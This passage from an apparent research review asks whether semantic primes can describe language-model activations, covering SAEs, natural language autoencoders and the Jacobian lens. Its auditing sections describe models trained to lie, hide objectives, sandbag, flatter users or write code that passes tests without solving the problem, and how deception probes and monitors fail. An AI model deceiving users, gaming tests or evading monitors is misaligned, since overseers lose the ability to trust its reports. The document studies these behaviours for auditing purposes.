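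One of their hypothetical examples suggests a better test. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Violated expectation" describes these cases only roughly. One might try to describe them in words close to NSM's primes as "before this, people could think: 'something of one kind will happen'; after this, something of another kind happened".

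A researcher could use this description to predict how strongly the feature responds to new texts, then revise the description and test it again. Suppose one familiar concept explains 30% of the variation in the feature's strength, five explain 70%, and twenty explain 95%. The feature would then look like a compound of familiar concepts. If the figures were 30%, 33% and 34%, it would be a more serious candidate for a new primitive. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure which pattern a real feature follows.

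They would also need to rule out a familiar concept encoded in an unfamiliar way. The helix for numbers depends only on the number, but it would fail a test that allowed only straight lines. So the descriptions should be allowed to combine familiar concepts and to arrange them in curves and cycles, and they should be tested on enough unseen texts to catch a formula that merely fits the examples.

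The unexplained part would also have to affect the model's answers. It could be noise, or a side effect of how the researcher located the feature. To check, she could copy only the unexplained part from one text to another, leaving the explained part unchanged. If this changed the model's answers in a consistent way, and random changes of the same size didn't, the model would be using something that the description had missed. Finding the same unexplained part in separately trained models would make it less likely to be an accident.

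A primitive also has to be a building block. To count as a primitive like WANT or CAUSE, the distinction should help build several of the model's other concepts, and altering it should change all of them in ways the researcher predicted. If it affected only one narrow behaviour, it might be an isolated concept with no familiar parts, much like the roots in event templates.

Even then, somebody might later find a good definition. The same could happen with WANT, which NSM's supporters consider basic because every attempt to define it has been circular. Researchers would therefore have to treat a new primitive in a model as provisional.

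Researchers could then try to teach the concept to people, as Schut and colleagues did with chess. If people learned to recognise it in new examples but still couldn't define it, the linguists' inventories would be incomplete, but the concept would not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. If nobody could learn it despite long practice, that would be evidence that the concept is alien, and a reason to doubt that people can fully explain the model.

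## How much of a model each inventory would cover

Even if a model had no unfamiliar concepts, most of its activity might involve things that no theory of word meaning addresses. A researcher has to decide what to count before measuring how much of the model a list covers.

### Three measures of coverage

The most common measure is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, define it as

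FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many tokens. A method that always returns the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) counts all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose a layer's activations vary along only two directions, with a variance of 90 along the first and 10 along the second, and only the second affects the model's output. An inventory that reproduces only the second direction would explain all of the layer's effect on the output, but its FVE would be 0.1, compared with 0.9 for an inventory that reproduces only the first.

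A researcher can avoid this problem by running the model with reconstructions in place of its activations and measuring how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is the *loss*, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. One way to turn the loss into a share is

share kept = (L_mean − L_rec) / (L_mean − L_orig)

where L_orig is the loss of the unaltered model, L_rec is the loss with reconstructions, and L_mean is the loss when the average activation replaces every activation. If these are 2.0, 2.6 and 8.0, the share is 5.4/6, or 90%. That sounds high, but an increase of 0.6 in the loss means that the probability of the right token has typically fallen by about 45%. The average can also hide the loss of a whole ability. A model that could no longer do mental arithmetic might still predict most web pages well,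 because few of their tokens depend on arithmetic.

The third measure is the share of an SAE's learned features that a researcher can describe in the inventory's terms. The result depends on the SAE. Suppose an SAE has 100 features and she can describe 60 of them with semantic primes. A larger SAE might replace ten of those 60 with five finer versions each, all still easy to describe. She could then describe 100 of 140 features, so coverage would rise from 60% to 71% even though the model is the same.

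This measure also leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance and a researcher can describe 70% of its features, she has accounted for about 56% of the variance, assuming the features contribute equally.

### The arithmetic of 65 directions

The 65 primes, with one direction each, would explain 1.6% of the variance in a layer with 4,096 dimensions if activations varied equally in every direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose, as a simple invented pattern, that the variance along the second main direction is half of that along the first, the variance along the third is a third of it, and so on. The best 65 directions would then explain

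(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/65) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/4,096) ≈ 4.76/8.90 ≈ 54%

and the worst 65 would explain about 0.2%. The length of the list therefore tells us very little about how much variance it explains.

The primes are also supposed to combine. The 65 primes can form 43,680 different sets of three, more than the 36,864 entries in the SmolLM2 dictionary that Marcílio-Jr and Eler labelled. They can form 677,040 sets of four and over eight million sets of five, and explications often use more than five primes. So a short list has more than enough combinations to give every entry in a large dictionary its own description.

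Using 65 primes makes the dictionary smaller but doesn't shorten the descriptions. Picking one triple out of 43,680 takes about 15.4 bits, and picking one entry from a dictionary of 32,768 takes 15.

If the model only adds the primes' directions, combining primes doesn't explain any more variance, because the sums stay in the same 65-dimensional subspace.

The model would have to combine primes in a way that produces new directions, such as by binding them to roles in a tensor product representation. If it can bind each prime to any of r roles, the results can span up to 65r dimensions. With ten roles, that is 650 dimensions, or about 16% of the layer. With 63 roles, it is 4,095 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions. Any 65 independent vectors bound to 63 roles would then explain nearly all the variance, so a high score would not be evidence for primes such as WANT and KNOW.

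Counting combinations also shows only what a list could express. Twenty-six letters can spell every English word, but the meaning of "dog" isn't made of D, O and G. To show that a model builds its concepts from primes, a researcher would still need a test like the one that swaps the analyses of "lend" and "melt".

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE looks like a more neutral inventory because nobody chooses its concepts in advance. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares SAEs with between 16,384 and 65,536 entries, and some other SAEs have millions. Even so, SAEs don't fully reconstruct the model's activations.

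Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that an SAE's error falls as its dictionary grows, but seems to level off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) then studied this error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They examined SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the error, h − ĥ, from the activation h.

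The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs miss some large subspaces almost entirely. In the middle layers, the part that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, if the number of active entries stayed about the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. Larger dictionaries may therefore never capture this part, at least with the same number of active entries.

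The unpredictable part raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, so it isn't just noise that later layers ignore. It is less clear how harmful SAE errors are in general. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raise the loss more than random changes of the same size, but two later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes that moved the activation towards another real one.

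As a dictionary grows, some of its new entries are for concepts that the smaller one lacked, and others are finer versions of entries it already had. Researchers call the second change *feature splitting*. For example, one entry for KNOW might split into separate entries for knowing a fact, knowing a person and knowing how to swim. Someone who examined only the smaller dictionary would conclude that the model represents KNOW as a single concept, while the larger dictionary would lead them to the opposite conclusion about the same model. Training an SAE doesn't establish which size is right.

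An SAE's size also affects which concepts it learns. Researchers at Anthropic found that, for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, how often a concept occurs in text predicts whether an SAE learns it. But common concepts aren't necessarily basic, since "Monday" is a common word and linguists wouldn't call it a primitive.

**Random seeds.** Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and a different start gives a different dictionary. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, reviews comparisons of SAEs trained from different seeds and reports that only a fraction of the features reliably reappear. Those features are concentrated in a fairly small group that matters most to the model's function.

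The arrangement of the features may be more stable than the features themselves. Lan and colleagues paired features from different models that were active on the same tokens, then compared how the paired features were arranged in each model. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more alike than when features were paired at random. But they first dropped pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, spaces and padding, as well as pairs whose top five tokens had no keyword in common. Dropping these pairs raised the scores considerably. The result therefore applies to the features that look most like concepts, and provides little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

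An SAE's features depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, including the SAE's size, how many features may be active at once and the random seed used to start training. Anyone who found that the primes describe 40% of an SAE's features would need to repeat the count with other sizes and seeds before treating 40% as a fact about the model.

### A small language for describing features

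Even with a fixed dictionary, someone has to decide what counts as a description. Labels in free English are often vague, and two labels for the same feature can differ widely. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) try a more restricted language with three primitives in *Semantic Regexes*, presented at ICLR in 2026. A *symbol* matches an exact string, such as "color". A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring". A *field* matches anything in a category, so the field for colour matches "red" and "blue".

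Users can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, mark a part as optional or restrict the whole pattern to a context. For instance, a field for political titles followed by a field for last names describes a feature that responds to a politician's name after the title. Boggust and colleagues developed the language by examining thousands of features by hand and adding to it until it could describe all of them.

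They then had GPT-4o-mini write and score descriptions for 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. The restricted descriptions scored about as well as those in ordinary English. They were also shorter, and more often came out the same when the model saw different examples of one feature:

| Description | Median length | Identical on repeated attempts |
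|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 characters | 33.6% |
| English, written from 5 examples | 55 characters | 12.2% |
| English, written from 20 examples | 139 characters | 0.0% |

This is the closest of these methods to a linguist's inventory, because it has a few primitives and rules for combining them. But the primitives (symbols, lexemes and fields) are kinds of pattern and have no meanings of their own. The meaning comes from ordinary English, since a user can write any word or phrase inside a field, including "political title". Testing NSM with this method would require allowing only primes, or explications written in primes, inside each field and measuring how far the scores fell.

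The descriptions also concern when a feature is active. The pattern for politicians' names has two parts, but this doesn't mean the model computes the feature from one feature for titles and another for names. Boggust and colleagues found that features in later layers need longer and more abstract descriptions. This would fit a model that builds complex features out of simpler ones, but also one that just has more complicated features in its later layers.

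Some features are hard to describe usefully in the language. When an SAE entry mixes many unrelated things, its description becomes a long list of alternatives, which counts as a description but explains very little. The third measure of coverage would therefore need a limit on description length. Without one, a researcher could describe almost any feature by listing the tokens that activate it.

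### Rebuilding activations from English

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has no dictionary. It uses an English description where an SAE uses a code, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and has to produce the activation:

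h → description → ĥ

They first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A paragraph of English can capture most of the variance in an activation, which is encouraging for explaining models in human terms. But the descriptions often include false claims about the text the model was reading. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that didn't appear in it. Such errors stayed about as frequent throughout training, even as FVE rose. Broad claims about the theme were more reliable than specific ones.

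*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an NLA that started out making implausible claims. By the end of training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. The reconstructor only needs descriptions that differ reliably between activations. If the verbalizer always wrote about cats when the activation concerned dogs, the reconstructor could learn to recover the dog activations from the cat descriptions.

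Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for secret codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording is unlikely to carry much hidden information. But this check would not catch descriptions that consistently swapped cats for dogs, because the swap would survive translation too.

FVE was also a poor guide to which NLA was most useful. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests of whether the descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways.

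NLA descriptions seem to contain more than a summary of the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify things such as the native language of the writer of an English essay. The model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay under almost all of 32 ways of asking.

For a theory of primitives, the important question is whether the parts of a description correspond to parts of the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports compositional structure in how NLAs handle word analogies, such as "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". But the parts in such analogies are usually ordinary concepts like royalty and sex, and primes may play no role. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the reconstructor may respond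 strongly to a change in the description that hardly affects the model under study, or the reverse. A correspondence between words and reconstructions could therefore be a property of the NLA alone.

### The small part that a model can put into words

The most striking mismatch between variance and importance comes from another Anthropic project, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues searched mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions that make a model likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

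They measure how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the last layer at that token and every later one, t′, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

They then multiply this matrix by the one the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each token, which gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for this kind of matrix. Averaging favours directions that lead to a word across many contexts over those that do so in only one.

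In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are active at a time. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-space* is the researchers' name for the activations that are combinations of a few of these directions.

Despite its size, the J-space has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using different parts of the items' representations and making every change equally large:

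| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | – | 88% |
| Part of each concept inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| Part of each concept outside the J-space | about 93% | 5% |

An inventory that reproduced only the part outside the J-space would explain most of the concept's variance, but it would miss nearly everything that determines which sport the model names.

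The second measure of coverage can also miss this gap. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, the model still made the same prediction at most positions in ordinary text, and it could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy fell substantially on questions that require chaining two facts, and dropped almost to zero with the heaviest version of the removal. An inventory that omitted the J-space could therefore preserve most of the model's ordinary predictions while losing much of its silent reasoning.

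Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens directions with SAE features. Only a small fraction of the features line up with the J-space, and the others mostly relate to syntax and low-level bookkeeping. This suggests that a theory of word meaning would describe only a small share of the features, even if it is right about the concepts that the model reasons with.

So a linguist could reasonably measure the coverage of the J-space alone, by counting how often words for the primes, such as "want", "know" and "because", appear among the active directions and comparing those counts with the counts for other words that are equally common in text. The lens can also be used on models from outside Anthropic. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) applied it to four open models and found that labels such as "water" became more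 active before a model switched to listing water animals.

The words reported so far are mostly complex. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 read a scenario in which it could blackmail someone, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "scandal". NSM's supporters would explicate each of these in several lines. This is only weak evidence against NSM, because the lens can only show tokens from the vocabulary. Even if the model had built its representation of leverage entirely from primes, the lens might show the single word that fits best.

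The lens also produces an unordered set of words, so it doesn't record who has leverage over whom. It can miss concepts that take more than one token to express. In the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, which may mean that those layers contain no such concepts or that the lens can't read them.

Capacity might be a more serious problem for full explications. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time, even counting every layer. An explication can easily need 15 or 20 different primes. But the primes in an explication are related, and when all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words in that category were present. The model could also hold parts of an explication outside the J-space, where the lens wouldn't show them.

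### Measuring the coverage of the primes

None of the tests of linguistic primitives described earlier gives a coverage figure for a language model. Balogh's figures for Schank's acts measure coverage of annotated events, not of a model's activations, and the abstract of *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* gives no coverage figure for the primes. Shani also notes that researchers have no shared benchmark for comparing ways of giving models explicit concepts, so a single figure would be hard to put in context.

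With an NLA, a researcher could measure the coverage of combinations of primes as well as single primes. They could train a verbalizer to write only in NSM's vocabulary and grammar, perhaps starting from explications by DeepNSM, and measure its FVE. If unrestricted English reached 0.7 and primes reached 0.6 with descriptions of the same length, the primes would explain about 86% as much variance as English.

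She would need to guard against codes even more carefully than with ordinary English. A sequence of 100 words drawn from 65 can carry up to about 600 bits, and the two networks could learn to use BIG and ABOVE as arbitrary signals. Translating each prime into another language and back wouldn't help, because an arbitrary signal would survive the translation. She could instead ask people who hadn't seen the original text to try to work out its subject from the description.

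She should also train a second verbalizer limited to 65 ordinary words, such as "dog", "house" and "run", plus the same grammatical words. These words can form as many sequences as the primes can. If the second verbalizer reached the same FVE, the first one's score would reflect how much information 100 words can carry, regardless of which 65 words are on the list.

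## What the choice of inventory means for auditing

A user asks a language model to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective has to show the speaker's gender. The model picks the feminine form. When the user then asks whether it believes she is male or female, it replies that it has no information about that. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models at the UK's AI Security Institute to behave like this, to test lie detectors on them.

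An audit of a model's internals checks whether the model has a belief, goal or intention that its outputs don't show. Auditors can't settle this by asking the model, since a model that hides something may also deny hiding it. They need either a list of what to look for in the activations or a method that proposes candidates, and each leaves out different things.

### Deception written in primes

A simplified explication of deception, again only an illustration, might be:

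- someone said something to someone else
- this something was not true, this someone knew it
- this someone wanted the other someone to think: "this is true"

Suppose an auditor has found reliable directions for SAY, KNOW, NOT, TRUE and WANT, and sets an alarm to go off when all five are active. The alarm would go off at the honest question "I want to know why you say this is not true". It would also miss many lies. If each direction responded in 95% of the cases where it should, and the errors were independent, all five would respond to only about 77% of lies (0.95⁵).

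The monitor also has to track who fills each role (role binding) and which participant is the model. A summary of *Othello* fits the explication, because Iago tells Othello things he knows are untrue and wants Othello to believe them. But a model that writes this summary isn't deceiving anyone. The monitor should respond only if the model itself is the one who speaks, knows and wants.

An audit has to track what NOT applies to as well as which primes are present, because the same primes appear in descriptions of lying, guessing and joking. A model is lying if it knows its statement is not true and wants the user to believe it. It may be guessing if it does not know whether the statement is true, as when it invents a reference, and it may be joking if it does not want the user to believe the statement.

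The statement can itself contain a negation. "The sky is not green" is negative but true, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that linear probes often confuse lying with negation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work that partly fixes this by adding negated sentences to the training examples. A direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with whether the sentence is affirmative, and the negated examples separate the two.

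To apply KNOW, an auditor has to decide whose belief counts. If a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, the character believes it, but the model's usual assistant persona would not. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts such answers as lies in its role-play dataset, because users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. An auditor who cares mainly about hidden intentions could reasonably decide otherwise. The explication fits either choice, since "someone" could be the character or the assistant.

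The auditor also needs evidence that the model has the belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead believe the claim, or repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

They tested some of their own models with tasks that draw on the belief without mentioning it, such as the French translation. Models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on that belief in 60% of these cases for one base model and 78% for another. A model that fully held the belief might still score below 100%, because it could answer some questions acceptably without using it.

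### What people count as a lie

The explication makes deception all or nothing. In 1981, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay tested whether people use the word "lie" that way. They started from three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote a story for each of the eight combinations in which these elements can be present or absent.

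The versions below are illustrations, not their stories. In all of them, Anna tells Ben, "The last bus has gone."

| False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Anna knows a bus is still coming and wants Ben to stay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Anna is reading Ben a line from a play, and knows a bus is still coming |
| Yes | No | Yes | Anna has misread the timetable, and says this so that Ben will think he can't get home, though she knows there is a night train |
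| Yes | No | No | Anna has misread the timetable |
| No | Yes | Yes | Anna wants Ben to stay and thinks a bus is still coming, but it left early |
| No | Yes | No | Anna is reading a line from a play and thinks a bus is still coming, but it left early |
| No | No | Yes | The bus has gone, and Anna says so to make Ben think he can't get home, though she knows there is a night train |
| No | No | No | The bus has gone, and Anna is being helpful |

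Participants said whether the speaker in each story had lied and how sure they were, which gave a score from 1 to 7. Eight stories make 28 pairs. In 19 of these, one story has every element of the other and at least one more, so it should seem more like a lie. According to the results quoted in hellog (2016), a blog about the history of English, all 19 comparisons came out as predicted, 18 of them significant at the 1% level. Coleman and Kay also compared stories that differed in exactly two elements, and found that the speaker's disbelief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and then the falsity of the statement.

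People judge some statements to be more of a lie than others. An NSM supporter could reply that people hesitate because they aren't sure what the speaker knew or wanted, but that explanation is weaker when a story states both. People who label examples for an auditor's monitor will disagree about the middle rows, so the monitor's measured accuracy will depend on whose labels the auditor uses.

Definitions of lying also cover different rows. The explication covers only the first row, because nobody can know that a true statement is untrue. Replacing KNOW with THINK and dropping the requirement that the statement be untrue adds the fifth row. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. They don't require an intention to deceive, so their definition covers the first two rows.

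All of these definitions leave out the seventh row, the misleading truth. In Coleman and Kay's example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for two weeks, though she had a date with him the night before. Participants rated this story near the middle of the scale. If a customer asks about safety complaints, a model could mislead them in much the same way by replying that the product has passed every inspection.

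A monitor built from the explication above would let this through, but the primes can express it:

- someone said something to someone else, this something was true
- this someone thought: "if I say this, this other someone will think something else, this something else is not true"
- this someone wanted this to happen

An auditor who had all 65 primes but had written an explication only for lying would still miss statements that are true but misleading, because she would have no explication for that kind of deception.

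The eight rows would also make a good test for any deception monitor. If a researcher trains a probe on ordinary lies and ordinary honest statements (the first and last rows), even a perfect score on those rows wouldn't show which of the three elements the probe detects, because all three change together. She could find out by testing the probe on the other six rows.

### Probes trained directly on deception

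Auditors can train a single probe on examples of deception without first finding the simpler concepts that make it up. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this by pairing the same factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't just detect whether the statement was true.

The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. If 1,000 of a million replies were deceptive, the probe would flag about 732 of them and 9,990 honest replies at the corrected threshold, so only about 7% of the flagged replies would be deceptive.

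Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe and a new one of their own, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
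|---|---|---|
| Probe from 2025 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of this drop comes from the threshold. On the trained models, the 2025 probe still ranked a lie above an honest reply about 75% of the time, although its balanced accuracy was close to guessing. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, higher than any of these detectors. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify that the models held their hidden beliefs.

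A probe can also succeed on its test set for the wrong reason. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues ran nine probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the first test, correct answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from characters such as a flat-earther, so a probe could pass by detecting the character's instructions. In the second, both answers appeared under the character's instructions. In the third, a prompt asked a simple question and requested the answer in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

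Each score below is the chance that a probe rates a correct answer as more honest than a false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always rates the false answer as more honest.

| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (2025) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
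| "Did you lie?" answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including answers that disobey an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes seem to detect, at least partly, whether the model is doing what somebody asked. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on data that included correct answers that disobeyed instructions, to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test didn't surprise them. Its 0.976 under the characters' instructions is better evidence, because they didn't train it on characters. They still expect it may fail in other ways. On Gemma 4, another model they tested, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading cues, but only 0.171 when both answers appeared under a character's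 instructions.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a single probe can detect every kind of deception. They took 16 types from a 1991 book, including evasion, concealment and partial truth, and trained a probe for each with a matching pair of instructions. On ten datasets, a generic deception probe averaged 0.689, where 0.5 is guessing. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, scored 0.721.

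Picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. This overstates what an auditor could achieve, because the probes were picked after the results were known. The choice is better than chance but not very dependable. When each dataset was split in half, the probe that came first on one half also came first on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

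Their list may also divide deception more finely than the model does. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores to the same texts, and the full set of 16 probes fell into four groups. On texts written to show a single type, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types, but ranked in the top three for only eight.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic about probes, describing them as effective at detecting sabotage and deception that models don't put into words. In one of its tests, a model gives the same answer to a question ten times out of ten. A hint then changes its answer, and the researchers ask it whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. A reader can't tell from the transcript whether the reply is a lie, so the probe has to use something other than the transcript. The result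 depends on whether the hint changed only what the model said and not what it believed, since a model that has seen an answer key might sincerely change its mind.

Some lies are about what the model itself knows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a test in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely claims not to know the answer. The explication for deception covers this case, with "I don't know" as the untrue statement, but a probe trained only on false claims about cities might miss it.

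None of these studies tests a monitor assembled from primes, so they don't show whether one would outperform a direct probe. Such a monitor would have to detect several things reliably and bind them correctly, while a direct probe needs only one direction. For now, the explication seems more useful for designing tests than for building a monitor. It can remind an auditor to check whose belief and whose wishes a probe detects, two of the points on which existing probes have failed.

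### When the list has a gap

Suppose an auditor's categories cover 60% of the harmful cases a model will produce, and her monitor catches 90% of those and none of the others. The monitor catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of all harmful cases. But she tested it only on cases from her own categories, so she reports 90%.

Out of 1,000 harmful cases, the monitor would miss 460, and 400 of these would be outside the list. A perfect monitor for the same categories would raise the share of harmful cases caught to only 60%. Extending the list to cover 80% of harmful cases, while still catching 90% of those, would raise it to 72%.

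A monitor may also catch some cases that it wasn't designed for. If c is the share of harmful cases in the listed categories, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and u the share that it catches elsewhere, the overall rate is

R = cr + (1 − c)u

With u at 20%, the monitor in the example would catch 62%. An auditor can't assume that u will be high, though. The generic probe in Natarajan and colleagues' experiments scored 0.984 on one dataset but 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on another where models lied under pressure.

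The auditor can't estimate c from her own test set, because it came from her list. She could ask people who haven't seen the list to collect harmful cases, then count how many fit the list. If 30 out of 50 did, her estimate of c would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But those people might overlook the same things she did. The coverage measures for activations don't give her c either, since they don't count harmful cases.

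### A hidden objective, and 56 altered models

An auditor can find out what her methods miss by testing them on a model in which somebody else has hidden something. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

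In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues had teams look for models that deliberately performed badly on tests. Access to outputs alone was not enough to identify these models.

Such games are hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer can't play again, and three successes out of four are weak evidence of how often other teams would succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single model with 56. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and succeeded if any was right.

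With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additional tools used a second model to write many varied prompts. One of these gave the audited model plain text to continue, outside the chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering the models towards honesty instead lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

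Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight when it could also see SAE features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in English, and in 15 runs each with two of the prompt-writing tools.

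In another case, the model wrote code that passed the tests for an impossible problem without solving it. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to this behaviour, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the behaviour. So even when the SAE has a relevant feature, an auditor has to work out what it implies.

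The dictionary might also have been a problem. The features came from public SAEs for Llama 3.3, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had altered. An SAE trained before the alteration may have no entry for an added behaviour, though it could still represent that behaviour as a combination of older entries.

These results come from behaviours that researchers added with narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. Average success rates also varied with the training method, from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

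### Known and unknown concepts

An auditor who already knows what she is looking for usually has better options than an SAE. Peng and colleagues, in their paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, summarise two large comparisons. One, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained directly on the activations, using 113 tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE classifiers did no better, even when the labels were scarce or noisy.

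The other comparison covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and further training also beat the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

An SAE's code is calculated from the activation, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and it usually contains less. SAEs may still make some information easier to use, and Peng and colleagues mention newer studies with better results. But for an auditor with a thousand labelled examples of a particular kind of lie, a probe on the original activations is the obvious first choice.

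Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover which concepts a model uses. In one study they discuss, a model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and intervention experiments supported this. A researcher might not have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

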